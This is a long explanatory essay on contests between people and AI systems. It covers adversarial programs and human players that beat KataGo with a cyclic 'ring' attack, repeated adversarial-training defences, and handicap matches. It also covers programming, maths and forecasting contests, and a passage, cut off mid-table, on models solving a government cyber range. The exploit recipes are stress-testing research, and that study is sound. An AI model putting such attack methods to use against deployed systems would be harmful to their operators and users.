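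Pelrine is a strong amateur, but not a professional. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a 2023 essay on the forum LessWrong, puts him at about 6 dan amateur when he was active, roughly the equivalent of an international master in chess. The essay describes his method as a recipe:

1. Build a small group that can just about survive inside the program's area.
2. Let the program surround it, and loosely surround the program's stones in turn.
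3. Start filling the ring's liberties, even if normal counting suggests that you will lose the race.
4. Answer only the threats that matter. The program will often play elsewhere instead of defending.

Pelrine told the Financial Times that learning this was "not completely trivial but it's not super-difficult", according to Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot*. A contributor to the forum thread mentions a 5-kyu player, well below Pelrine's level, who had also reported succeeding about two months earlier.

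Engadget's headline rightly mentions that Pelrine had help. He received none during the games, but a program had already found the method he used, after more than a million training games. Commenters on the LessWrong essay disagreed about how much this mattered. One thought it misleading to say that people had beaten KataGo, because the strategy came from a large computer search. The essay's author replied that chess players also prepare with computers, and nobody credits the computer with their wins.

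Both views are reasonable, but they concern different claims. Where the method came from doesn't affect the worst-case claim, because an opponent who can reliably beat the program exists either way, but it does matter for the claim that people are good at finding such weaknesses. Go players had used KataGo heavily for about three years, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited this weakness before. By contrast, a team at OpenAI's public Dota 2 test worked out a winning plan on its own in a weekend.

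### Repairs and new attacks

Wu began repairing KataGo in December 2022. He took positions from the attacker's games, added variations by hand, and had KataGo start 0.08% of its self-play games from them. He later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. This is a form of adversarial training, or training a system on the inputs that defeat it.

The repair worked well against the original attacker. Against a KataGo network from May 2023, that attacker won only 5.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and none of 400 when it played with search. Wang and colleagues then continued training the attacker against the repaired networks. Its win rate recovered to 47% against KataGo with 4,096 visits and to 17.5% with 100,000. The attacker still built rings, but at the side of the board instead of in the corner.

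Wu had expected something like this, writing in the forum thread that KataGo had improved most in positions close to the final capture and would take longer to learn to avoid the trouble earlier on.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences much more thoroughly. Several of them had also worked on the first paper. Their table would look roughly like this, with each new attacker's result against a program using 65,536 visits:

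| Defence | Win rate of earlier attackers | Win rate of new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo's added positions, May 2024 network | 0% for the original attacker | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A few percent | 42% |
| A different type of neural network | 2.5% for the original attacker, at 512 visits | 78% |

**Added positions.** Wu's own repair was to add positions from the attack to KataGo's training. After much more training, the December 2023 network still lost 65% of its games to a new cyclic attacker when it used 4,096 visits. With 65,536 visits it lost 27%, according to the team's summary, *Beyond the Board*. Wu added positions from the new attack in February 2024, but another attacker then won more than half its games against the May network.

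Tseng and colleagues also found a weakness unrelated to rings. In the "gift attack", KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. Normally it could take one stone back, but Go forbids moves that repeat an earlier board position, and the attacker arranges the board so that this rule blocks the recapture. A group of the attacker's stones that had seemed dead then survives. The attack won 91% of games against the December network with 512 visits, but it won less often when KataGo searched more.

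Over nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues alternately trained KataGo against the latest attacker and the attacker against the latest KataGo. In each round, KataGo soon won over 95% of its games against the attacker it had just trained on, if it used enough search. The final attacker still won 42% of its games against the final KataGo at 65,536 visits, although training it had taken only about a quarter as much computing power. They also trained a separate attacker that had never played the intermediate versions. It won 81% at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, so this defence did make attacks trained with little computing power less effective against deeper search.

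Replacing the convolutional network did not remove the problem, though it might have if Wu's explanation was complete. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimate that it reached the level of top human players with 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. Even with twice as many visits, it lost 78% of games to a new cyclic attacker. The original attacker, which had never played this program before, also won a few games.

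That result rules out convolutional networks as the only cause, since a different type of network evidently learned a similar error. Wu had said beforehand that either outcome was possible, and his account of how the count goes wrong may still be right for convolutional networks. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because an opponent with the same habits never tests them.

People could also carry out several of the new attacks. Human players see little difference between the various rings and find them all about equally easy to defend against, but KataGo seems to have learned each variation almost separately. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to stop them, so faster ways of finding attacks might make this kind of training more successful. Tseng and colleagues also suggest training against a wider population of opponents,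 or letting the program keep learning while people try to exploit it, which is similar to Libratus's nightly repairs.

The newest network in these tests dates from May 2024. KataGo has continued to train since then, and by the summer of 2026 it supported transformers, which play more strongly with the same amount of computation. Its current win rate against a newly trained attacker could be higher or lower than these figures suggest. The earlier results are a good reason not to assume that greater strength or a new type of network has fixed the problem. Shin Jinseo's wins in 2026 don't show whether the weakness remains, since he apparently didn't use this attack.

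### Does KataGo deserve the word "superhuman"?

Wang and colleagues first released their paper in November 2022 as *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*. The attack in that version was the passing trick. They changed "Professional-Level" to "Superhuman" after adding the cyclic attack, which beat KataGo at settings far stronger than any human player. The new title makes a stronger claim about the attack, but it also raises the question of how a program can be superhuman if amateurs beat it.

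A LessWrong essay argued that probably no Go program was superhuman, because strong human players could now beat the strongest programs. On this view, players win by knowing things their opponents don't, and only the score counts. The essay's author had first called Go "unsolved", but changed the title after readers pointed out that a solved game is one for which somebody has worked out perfect play.

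The attack doesn't change KataGo's strength in normal play, and a professional who plays normal Go against it will still lose nearly every game. In *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023), the research team argued that a system can surpass top professionals and still have such weaknesses. Adam Gleave, who led the project, later told Scientific American in *Can AI Be Superhuman?* (2024) that his team had started using the narrower phrase "typically superhuman". Wu similarly called strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not "in the worst cases".

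That wording fits the evidence better than either title. KataGo's results support the typical-case claim, but Pelrine's games refute the worst-case claim for the versions he played. The essay is right that his wins were real wins at Go, under normal rules and even against a large handicap. But it goes too far in treating them as settling the whole question, because by that standard the attacking program, which loses to novices, would also be superhuman.

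How KataGo typically performs still depends on its opponents. Before the attack was public, almost nobody who played KataGo built rings on purpose. Now anyone can read the method, and an unrepaired copy on an open server could lose to every strong amateur who has read it.

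## The 2026 handicap match between Shin Jinseo and KataGo

By 2026 few people in Go doubted that KataGo would beat any professional who played it normally on even terms, but they knew much less about how large its advantage was. In July, the Korea Economic Daily and a publisher of maths textbooks staged a three-game match in Seoul between KataGo and Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player, who started every game with two stones on the board. In 부산일보's *AI를 이긴 것이 아니라… 격차를 줄였다는 확신* (2026), an interview from the day after the match, Shin said he had chosen this handicap himself and that people still couldn't hold out against the program in an even game.

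### From "who wins?" to "by how much?"

A program that would beat Shin 99% of the time and one that would beat him 99.99% of the time would both probably win all three games of an even match, so the result would not distinguish them. If organisers instead adjust a handicap until each side wins about half the games, the size of the handicap measures the gap between the player and the program. Go suits this method because the handicap comes in steps of one stone and the final score is in points.

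Black normally plays the first stone anyway, so a two-stone handicap adds only one extra move, as Lantz, in *go lives*, describes it. White usually also gives up komi, apart from half a point to prevent ties. Players can estimate the total value from komi. About 7 points make an even game fair, so moving first instead of second changes the result by about 14 points, and a whole extra move should be worth roughly that much:

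7 (no komi) + 14 (one extra move) = 21 points

Computer estimates are slightly lower. Live in the Future's *The World's Most AI-Like Go Player Just Beat AI* gives the organisers' figure as 18 to 18.5 points. Efimenko (2026), a student reviewing an online course about the match in *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo*, got 19 from a Go program. According to psygo's *Standard Go Positions with AI Evaluations*, professionals guessed such values until KataGo began to evaluate positions in points. Psygo also warns that KataGo may be unreliable in unusual positions. The calculations below use 18.5.

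Lantz calls two stones "only a slight advantage". Two stones are a small part of a game that lasts over 200 moves, but 18.5 points is a huge lead between players of equal strength.

### Three games in Seoul

Shin had five hours for each game, plus one 30-second overtime period. KataGo ran on four RTX 3090 graphics cards and had to move within 20 seconds. Efimenko writes that the handicap stones and the extra time together were meant to give both sides a roughly equal chance. Shin also had good reason to try hard, since he earned 250 million won in fees and bonuses, and a luxury car for winning at least two games, according to 일간스포츠's *'인간이 AI 이겼다' 신진서, 카타고에 역전 우승…공식 2점 접바둑 첫 2연승* (2026).

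| Game | Moves | Shin's result | KataGo's implied edge in an even game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 July | 245 | Lost by resignation | More than 18.5 points |
| 19 July | 290 | Won by 4.5 points | 14 points |
| 21 July | 221 | Won by 11.5 points | 7 points |

The last column subtracts Shin's winning margin from his head start.

The Korean press changed its verdict with each game. After the first, 이 (2026), in *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*, wrote that Shin, too, had failed to get over the wall of AI. Two days later, 천 (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, wrote that he had surpassed AI with a two-stone handicap. After the third game, the same reporter credited him in a headline with giving humanity hope.

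Shin had much more time than KataGo. The second game took about 4 hours 50 minutes. KataGo made about 145 moves at no more than 20 seconds each, so it used at most 48 minutes, which leaves about four hours for Shin. Go players disagreed online about how much the 20-second limit mattered. Some thought it kept KataGo from searching deeply enough against such a strong opponent, while others estimated that it still allowed more than 100,000 visits a move. If that estimate is right, KataGo was searching far more than it needs to play above human level, and more time might have made little difference.

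### What changed after the first game

In the first game, KataGo's unexpected opening moves unsettled Shin, and he lost a fight. Live in the Future quotes him as later saying, "I simply copied AI moves, which led to heavy fighting". Such fighting favors KataGo, which calculates better than he does. According to 이데일리's *AI 흉내보다 내 바둑 뒀다"...카타고 2연승 거둔 '인간 최강' 신진서* (2026), he then returned to his own style of play.

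This meant keeping the game simple. A player who starts 18.5 points ahead can safely give up a point here and there if each loss removes a chance for complications. In the third game Shin avoided fights from the opening, built up a large area at the top and in the centre, and kept his lead to the end. Some Go players admired the very long standard opening sequence he used in one of his wins. Such a sequence gives both sides an equal result, so it preserves the lead while filling much of the board, which leaves the program less room to outplay its opponent.

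정 (2026) writes in *알파고 이후 10년, 다시 만나는 인공지능과 인간* that Shin won the second game with a strategy he had prepared for more than a month, so the change was probably less sudden than it sounds. He may have had the right plan before the match and only trusted it after losing.

Live in the Future argues from the three implied gaps that KataGo's advantage depends on Shin's style, since the gap was over 18 points when he fought and only 7 when he played calmly. This is plausible, but the article concedes that three games can't separate the effect of style from ordinary variation. Shin could also have improved at this task after playing two long games against KataGo.

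### How large a gap fits three games

If Shin and KataGo were exactly equal at two stones, Shin would win at least two games out of three half the time. The match result is therefore consistent with a well-chosen handicap, but it doesn't rule out a rather poor one. Using the earlier method for short matches, the one-sided 95% lower bound on Shin's true win rate is about 14%, and the corresponding upper bound is about 98%.

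The margins contain more information than the wins, but Shin resigned the first game, so any estimate requires an assumed margin for it. This table shows KataGo's average edge in an even game under three assumptions about that margin, with the usual 95% range for an average of three results.

| Assumed margin of Shin's loss in game 1 | Estimated edge | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 13.5 points | −2 to 29 |
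| 10 points | 16.5 points | −11 to 44 |
| 20 points | 20 points | −21 to 61 |

The best guess is a gap of 13 to 20 points, or about two stones. But all three ranges include zero, so these games alone don't rule out that Shin is KataGo's equal. Other evidence, including Shin's own view, makes that very unlikely. The ranges are so wide partly because three games are too few to estimate reliably how much the margin varies from game to game. If we assume a standard deviation of 10 points, the middle estimate becomes 16.5 ± 11, or roughly 5 to 28 points. Narrowing this to ± 3 would take about 43 games on the same assumption.

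Shin's winning margins may understate how well he was doing, because a player who is safely ahead gives up points to avoid risk. Playing more games wouldn't fix this. The student who valued the handicap at 19 points wanted to see a match in which Shin received 19 points and no extra stones. That would measure the gap more directly, because the game would start from an empty board.

A two-stone gap would be small by the standard of an old remark about perfect play. In a forum thread, *Code Name* (2026), one player recalled the remark, which he thought came from Go Seigen, one of the great players of the twentieth century. It said that against God, he would be uncertain of the result with a two-stone handicap and fairly sure of winning with three, and with four he could bet his life on the game. The ring attack shows that KataGo is not perfect, so Shin must be further from perfect play than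 from KataGo, and the remark may have been too optimistic.

Handicaps also measure only the gap in ordinary play. Kellin Pelrine beat KataGo while giving it nine stones, but that doesn't make him nine stones stronger than the program.

### Does KataGo play well from behind?

The estimate also depends on how good KataGo is at giving a handicap, which takes a different skill from playing an even game. Self-play teaches a program to expect replies as good as its own. Suppose that a trap costs 1 point if the opponent answers correctly and gains 15 if they don't. Against a copy of itself that always finds the answer, the program loses a point by trying it. Against a person who goes wrong 10% of the time, the trap gains on average:

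0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 15 = +0.6 points

A player who starts 18.5 points behind needs gambles like this, but a program that assumes its opponent will reply perfectly will reject them. Shin thought KataGo had this fault. "AI's weakness is that it is too perfect," he told the Korea Economic Daily, explaining that it wouldn't take long shots even when it was losing.

The program's estimate of the winner has the same limitation, because it is for a game in which both sides play on like a program. 일간스포츠 reports that in the third game, an AI estimate of Shin's chance of winning never fell below 99%, so it was already that high at the start. Shin had started the first game with the same two handicap stones and lost.

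Researchers have tried to train for this. *SAI* (Morandin, Amato and colleagues, 2019) describes programs for the small 9-by-9 board that aim for high scores and can recover from a deficit. KataGo has settings that make it take more risks in handicap games. Some viewers suspected from the strange opening of the first game that the organisers had used such settings, and wondered whether they had kept them for the third game, which was much plainer. If the settings did change, the three games were not all played by the same system.

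Chess suggests how much special training could matter. In chess, the stronger side gives odds by starting without a pawn or a piece. In 2016 the engine Komodo gave the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura fairly small odds, such as a pawn, and won 2½–1½ over four games. In 2020 it gave the grandmaster David Smerdon a knight and lost 5–1. Many players assumed that no engine could give a grandmaster a knight and still win, since the grandmaster could exchange pieces and win with the extra one.

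Then developers trained versions of the engine Leela Chess Zero specifically for odds games. These versions have been available to play online since 2024 and have often beaten grandmasters at knight odds. They keep the position complicated and set traps that would fail against another engine. Many of these games were fast, and people make more mistakes in fast games, so the results aren't directly comparable with Komodo's. Still, training for the handicap helped much more with knight odds than making engines stronger at ordinary chess had. A Go program trained in the same way might well beat Shin at two stones, and perhaps at three. The match tested KataGo as the organisers set it up, so Shin's result probably understates what a Go program could do against him.

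### The April test with a moving handicap

Another event in Seoul, on 14 April 2026, used a handicap that changed by one stone after every game, depending on the result. Its organisers made much the same argument about self-play in PR Newswire's *Beyond AlphaGo, Can AI Earn Trust Even in Human Context?* (2026). Their program, GreenSpot, ran on a single RTX 4090 and played seven games against different professionals, with no komi. Each player had five minutes, plus three 30-second overtime periods.

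A forum user, xela, collected the results in *Code Name*:

| Handicap | Games | Won by the professional |
|---|---|---|
| 3 stones | 1 | 0 (lost on time) |
| 4 stones | 1 | 1 |
| 5 stones | 3 | 1 |
| 6 stones | 2 | 2 |

If each human win removed a stone and each loss added one, the games in this table must have been played at 5, 6, 5, 6, 5, 4 and finally 3 stones, in that order. Hearing tests similarly make a tone quieter after each correct answer and louder after each miss. The level settles around the point where the person succeeds half the time. Adjusting the handicap this way is more efficient than fixing it because it moves away from levels at which one side nearly always wins.

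The handicap averaged just under five stones but had not settled when the test ended. The professionals had won three games in a row before losing the last game on time.

Five stones is far more than Shin's two, but this doesn't show that GreenSpot is stronger than KataGo. The professionals ranked between 313th and 446th in the world, or at a similar level in Korea, and they had minutes instead of hours. They played anonymously, and one sceptic quoted in the thread doubted the quality of their play. Xela wondered whether the developers had trained GreenSpot to provoke mistakes, which would make it better at handicap games without making it better at even ones. The organisers could have compared the programs by having KataGo play the same professionals under the same conditions.

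### The first human to do what?

PC Gamer's headline claim of a first series win is hard to judge because it depends on what counts as a series and an advanced engine, but Pelrine's earlier wins without a handicap make it doubtful. The article also said Shin's win on 21 July made him the first human to defeat KataGo, which is wrong because he had already beaten it two days earlier.

Handicap wins against strong programs weren't new either. Lee Sedol won one against the South Korean program HanDol in December 2019, then lost the next game (Smith, 2019, *Human vs AI handicap go*). The narrower claim in 일간스포츠 fits the conditions much better: Shin was the first professional to win two official games in a row against KataGo with two stones since AI became much stronger.

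Shin described the result more modestly than most headlines did. He told Busan Ilbo that he didn't think of himself as having won, and that the main result was his new confidence that people could narrow the gap with AI. He had been less hopeful in January 2019, when he was 18 and had lost to HanDol. He told Aju News then that it would be "a little difficult for my generation of professional players to win". But the match can't show that the gap has narrowed, because nobody had measured it in the same way before.

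A repeat would help with that, and the sponsor plans to hold the event again next year. Shin has said he would like to try under less favourable conditions. The next smaller handicap is to play first without komi, a head start of about 7 points. He should win about half of those games if KataGo's real edge is 7 points, as the third game alone would suggest, but lose most of them if it is closer to 20.

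## Contests between people and general-purpose models

The programs in the earlier matches could each play only one game. In the programming, mathematics and forecasting contests of 2025 and 2026, most AI entrants were large language models or systems built around them. Such models can also draft a letter or debug a website. A win by one of these entrants is better evidence of general ability than a win by KataGo, because nobody designed the underlying model around the rules of a single contest.

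Reaction times and camera views hardly matter when contestants solve written problems. What needs checking instead is how much computing the model used, how many attempts it had and how much people helped it. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem each time it tries. If a company runs it 50 times and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one correct solution is:

1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 99.5%

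A system that generates many candidate solutions must also recognise the correct one, which is often feasible in programming because it can run and test each candidate. "The model solved the problem" is true whether the model made one attempt or 50, but a person in a five-hour contest doesn't have time to make 50 attempts.

### Two AtCoder finals

AtCoder, a Japanese company, runs programming contests with two kinds of final. In the Heuristic division, contestants work on a single optimisation problem. Sakana AI, which enters its own agent in AtCoder's open contests, compares these problems to planning deliveries or factory production. Nobody expects a perfect answer, and contestants keep improving their programs' scores until time runs out.

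In July 2025 an OpenAI model competed in the ten-hour Heuristic final in Tokyo. It finished second to Przemysław Dębiak, a former OpenAI employee and a co-author of the OpenAI Five paper. GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions* (2025) gives the scores as about 1.81 trillion points for Dębiak and 1.65 trillion for the model, a margin of 9.5%. The model led early on and ran without human help throughout, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026).

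Dębiak announced that humanity had prevailed "(for now!)". The contest had only one problem, so his margin of victory is weak evidence of who would have won on a different one. The model finished ahead of every other finalist, which is arguably more informative than its loss to Dębiak. Dębiak said he was "barely alive" by the end, and a longer contest might have suited the model better.

Accounts differ on how general this model was. heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025) calls it specially adapted and GovTech calls it custom, while The Decoder reports that OpenAI has stressed in all these contests that it did not train its systems for the particular competition. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI adapted only the tools around the model. Detailed logs would help settle such questions. Sakana AI published the logs of one of its agent's contests, including the analysis the agent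 wrote during the contest.

In 2026 OpenAI entered an AI in the Algorithm division of the AtCoder finals, where an answer is either right or wrong. The AI solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points to the runner-up's 4,300. No human finalist solved problems C or E. OpenAI sponsored the event, which offered 600,000 yen to anyone who finished first and beat the AI.

The Decoder reported that two hours into that final, the system had failed several attempts at problems D and E, and that it needed about three hours to solve D. Borys Minaiev, a former world champion in student programming who works at OpenAI, said it had usually finished earlier contests in under an hour. He described the system as a model comparable to GPT-5.6, with no internet access and a small program around it to increase the computing it used during the contest. He did not say how much computing it used.

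This is good evidence that the system could beat the best people at new problems of this kind in a few hours. The contest Dębiak won was a different kind of test, because a heuristic problem rewards hours of gradual improvement.

### Twelve problems in Baku

The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) held its 2025 World Finals in Baku, Azerbaijan, on 4 September. The 139 university teams, each with three students sharing one computer, had five hours to solve 12 problems. Only completely correct programs counted. The number of problems solved decided the ranking, with total time as the tiebreaker, and the top four teams won gold medals.

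Google and OpenAI each entered a system in the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals, outside the official ranking. *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Lin and Cheng, 2025) describes Google's entry. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) collected statements from OpenAI's researchers about theirs.

| | Google | OpenAI |
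|---|---|---|
| System | An advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | GPT-5 and an experimental reasoning model |
| Problems solved | 10 | 12 |
| Place it would have taken | 2nd | 1st |
| Time | 5 hours, starting 10 minutes after the students | 5 hours |
| Tools | Terminals for running code and tests | A place to run code, without internet access |
| Rejected submissions | Not stated | 8, all on the hardest problem |

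Each AI entry used more than one agent or model. Several Gemini agents proposed solutions, tested them, and revised them based on all the attempts so far. Both OpenAI models generated solutions, and the experimental one chose which to submit. Students also share ideas, but each team has only three members. Neither company said how many candidate solutions its system considered.

OpenAI solved the hardest problem on its ninth submission. The rules allow repeated submissions, although each rejection adds 20 minutes to a team's time if it later solves the problem. Penalties couldn't have moved OpenAI out of first place, because it solved 12 problems and the best student team solved only 11. But its solution to the hardest problem is weaker evidence of reliability than the other 11, which were correct on the first submission, because someone using the model for work may have no judge to reject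 wrong answers.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025), an official judge evaluated OpenAI's submissions alongside those of the students. ICPC also confirmed that Google's solutions were complete and accepted, but Lin and Cheng note in their post that this review did not cover the system, the processes or the underlying model. Outsiders therefore have only Google's word that its system had no human help.

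Gemini took less than half an hour to solve problem C, which no student team solved. The task was to fill a set of reservoirs as quickly as possible by opening and closing a network of ducts. Gemini gave each reservoir a priority value, worked out the best flow for any given set of values, and then searched for the values that constrained the flow most. It placed second but failed on two problems that students solved, so its rank doesn't mean that it could do everything the teams below it could.

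OpenAI's result is the stronger evidence of general ability, since GPT-5, a model already on sale to the public, found 11 of the 12 solutions. Lin and Cheng go further and argue that the contest's skills "are the same skills needed in many scientific and engineering fields", such as designing drugs. The contest didn't test that claim, because it gave contestants three advantages that drug designers lack: every problem was stated exactly, the problem setters thought students could solve it in an afternoon, and the judge responded to each submission at once.

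### The Mathematical Olympiad

At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), school students write proofs for six problems, worth seven points each, over two days, with four and a half hours each day. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI both scored 35 out of 42 (Chen, 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*). Each solved five problems completely, which earned the minimum score for a gold medal. Both kept to the students' time limits. Willison notes that neither used tools, so they couldn't test their answers by running code as they did at the ICPC.

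The choice of grader matters more for written proofs than for programs, because a computer can test a program but an expert has to judge whether a proof has gaps. The Olympiad's graders marked Google's proofs. OpenAI recruited three former medallists to mark its proofs, and they had to agree on every score. Experts chosen by the company are less independent, but OpenAI also published the proofs so other mathematicians could look for mistakes.

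Google disclosed that it gave its model a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and some general hints about Olympiad questions. Students also prepare with past solutions and advice from coaches, though they can't take notes into the exam. Neither company published its computing costs. Gregor Dolinar, the Olympiad's president, cautioned that the organisers could not check how much computing the systems used or whether people helped them.

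A year later a model from the Chinese company RedNote scored all 42 points, the first perfect score by an AI system, according to Chen. Estado de Minas' *IA alcança humanos e gabarita Olimpíada Internacional de Matemática* (2026) said in its headline that AI had caught up with people. Five students had perfect scores in 2025, so "caught up" is about right. The exam could not show more than that, because a system that can only just solve all six problems gets the same score as one that solves them easily.

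### Forecasting: the Cup and the professionals

Nobody knows the answers to a forecasting contest yet, so they can't be in a language model's training data, which is a common worry with other tests. But forecasting involves more luck than mathematics does. A forecaster who gives an event a 30% chance may have judged it correctly and still score badly when it happens.

The forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) runs the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament with new topical questions every week and $5,000 in prizes. The blogger Scott Alexander writes in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that each season has about fifty questions. In spring 2026, people came first and second, and a system from the start-up Preseen came third. AI systems took the top two places in the summer season, which ended in September.

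The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best people. A year later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he thought they were close, but he called results like these "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions". He works with Preseen, so he had some reason to be more enthusiastic.

Metaculus also runs a head-to-head comparison called FutureEval. Ten professional forecasters and a large number of bots answer the same questions, and the bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. The bot team is the ten bots that did best on a separate set of questions, so a bot can't get onto the team through luck on the questions used to score the teams. Metaculus combines each team's forecasts into one, mostly by taking the median, and scores the two teams against each other.

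Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, lists the scores for every season so far:

| Season | Professionals' lead (points per question) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 11.3 | 0.7 to 21.8 |
| Q4 2024 | 8.9 | −1 to 18.8 |
| Q1 2025 | 17.7 | 7.0 to 28.3 |
| Q2 2025 | 20.0 | 11.4 to 28.6 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 | −2.4 to 4.9 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 | about −6 to 7 |

The last range follows from the reported p-value of 0.935, which implies a standard error of about 3.2 points. The professionals could plausibly have been six points better or six points worse. Metaculus warned after the spring season, when the range was narrower, that such a result "should not be confused with a tie". The improvement since 2025 is much more certain because a fall from 20.0 to 0.26 is about 3.7 standard errors. The change between spring and summer 2026 could easily be due to luck.

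### Why a bot can win the Cup without beating the professionals

AI systems came first and second in the Cup the same summer that the ten best bots finished very slightly behind the professionals. The two results measure different things, so they don't conflict.

A tournament rewards the best single entry, and with about fifty questions the best entry is usually lucky as well as good. Suppose the serious contenders are 20 people and 20 bots, all equally skilled. The chance that bots take both top places is:

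20/40 × 19/39 ≈ 24%

A team comparison depends much less on one forecaster's luck. Taking the median also cancels out individual mistakes, which helped the bots. In the spring season, the top bot alone finished 4.5 points behind the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots finished around two points behind. Adding more bots widened the gap, and in the summer a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points. Whether "AI" matches people therefore depends heavily on which systems are included.

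The professionals looked stronger in the individual rankings than in the team result. Four of the ten ranked above every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. Metaculus considers this comparison less rigorous, because chance is more likely to misplace someone when a ranking includes more individuals. The scoring method also matters, because the professionals did better on 64% of the spring questions but the bots often won by larger margins.

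The choice of comparison group can also make a ranking look better or worse. According to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a Gemini bot that Metaculus ran came 37th of 551 entrants in the summer 2025 Cup, but it also came 37th among the 51 who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions. Many people answer a few questions and stop, whereas a bot can keep answering for as long as someone pays for it.

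It is also debatable how far these results apply to general-purpose models. Alexander writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that the leading systems are usually specialised ones from start-ups, with models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind. The winner of the spring bot tournament, for example, ran several research tools in parallel, consulted language models and combined the results of repeated runs. Metaculus entered 65 simpler bots, which gave different models the same prompt, and none reached the top ten. A specialised system still relies heavily on a general model, but the software around the model evidently improves the results.

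Other comparisons also put AI close to the best human forecasters. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared AI with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, on the institute's own benchmark. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that AI forecasts rely on market prices and so can't correct for a market's overreaction to news. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the argument. It also cited the professionals' large lead on Metaculus, which has since almost disappeared. But its point about time horizons still holds, because the Metaculus questions resolve within months and so don't show who would be better at predicting the next ten years.

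### Musk's League of Legends challenge

On 25 November 2025 Elon Musk proposed that Grok 5, a general-purpose model from his company xAI, play the best human team at League of Legends in 2026. League of Legends, made by Riot Games, is a five-against-five game much like Dota 2. Sheep Esports (2025) reports that the reigning world champions, the South Korean team T1, accepted at once, and that a co-founder of Riot replied, "Let's Discuss".

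Under Musk's two limits, Grok would have to watch the monitor through a camera, seeing no more than a person with normal eyesight, and could not react or click faster than a human. According to Sheep Esports' *Grok 5 wants to face the best LoL team* (2025), it would also have to learn by reading and experimenting, without game-specific training data.

These terms address the main complaints about the earlier video-game matches. Grok would have to find everything on the screen, whereas OpenAI Five and AlphaStar received game data, even after DeepMind gave AlphaStar a camera and tighter action limits. A win without game-specific training would also be much stronger evidence of general ability than OpenAI Five's win over OG was.

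The speed limit is vague. Musk wrote "no faster than human", while Sheep Esports describes the limits as average human capabilities, and an average person is much slower than a professional. A cap on average speed would also allow fast bursts in fights, as it did for AlphaStar. Musk's terms don't limit accuracy.

It is also unclear what would count as training for the game. If "experimenting" means a few dozen practice games, Grok would be learning roughly as a person does, but millions of games would amount to self-play. In *TLoL*, miscellaneousstuff, a developer who has tried to build a League of Legends program, points out that anti-cheat software makes automated play difficult, so xAI would probably need Riot to provide a special version of the game for training. The organisers would then have to say how much Grok had played.

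Musk also left out most of the conditions that had determined what the Dota 2 results showed. He didn't say which characters the teams could choose from, how many games they would play, or whether T1 could study Grok's earlier games. Nor did he say whether one copy of Grok would control all five characters or each character would have its own copy. A single copy would coordinate the characters perfectly, while separate copies would need some way to communicate, as people do.

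Speed might have been a bigger problem for Grok than for T1. In November 2025 a developer had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 play League of Legends by controlling a computer. It clicked and typed fairly effectively but lost because it responded too slowly. Claude models did not finish even Pokémon Red, a children's game that waits for the player's next move, until May 2026, when Opus 4.7 did so in about 112,000 steps, according to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

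The match does not appear to have taken place. xAI had still not released Grok 5 in November 2026. GameK's *Biểu cảm của Faker chiếm trọn spotlight sau trận thua của T1* (2026) reported that T1 lost to the Chinese team BLG at that year's World Championship, so "the best human team" may no longer mean T1.

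## What the matches teach about testing frontier models

A frontier evaluation tests what the most capable current AI models can do, including dangerous tasks such as breaking into computer networks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) notes that many developers have committed to using such measurements to decide which precautions a model needs. Misreading an evaluation can therefore do more damage than misreading a Go match. People can misread both in much the same ways, because an evaluation, like a match, tests one version of a system, under chosen conditions, a limited number of times.

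### A hardened network with nobody defending it

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks and defence). AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

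Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The models started on a computer connected to this network but had no login. Their goal was to take control of the research systems by recovering a scrambled copy of the administrator's password. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the models received only this objective. They formed hypotheses about the services they were attacking, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools.

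Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI's earlier ranges contained a weak path for models to find, but this range did not. The table adds lower bounds on the success rates, calculated with the method used earlier for short matches.

| Model | Successes in completed runs | Lower bound on true success rate | Median time | Median cost |
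|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 78% | 15.4 hours | $168 |
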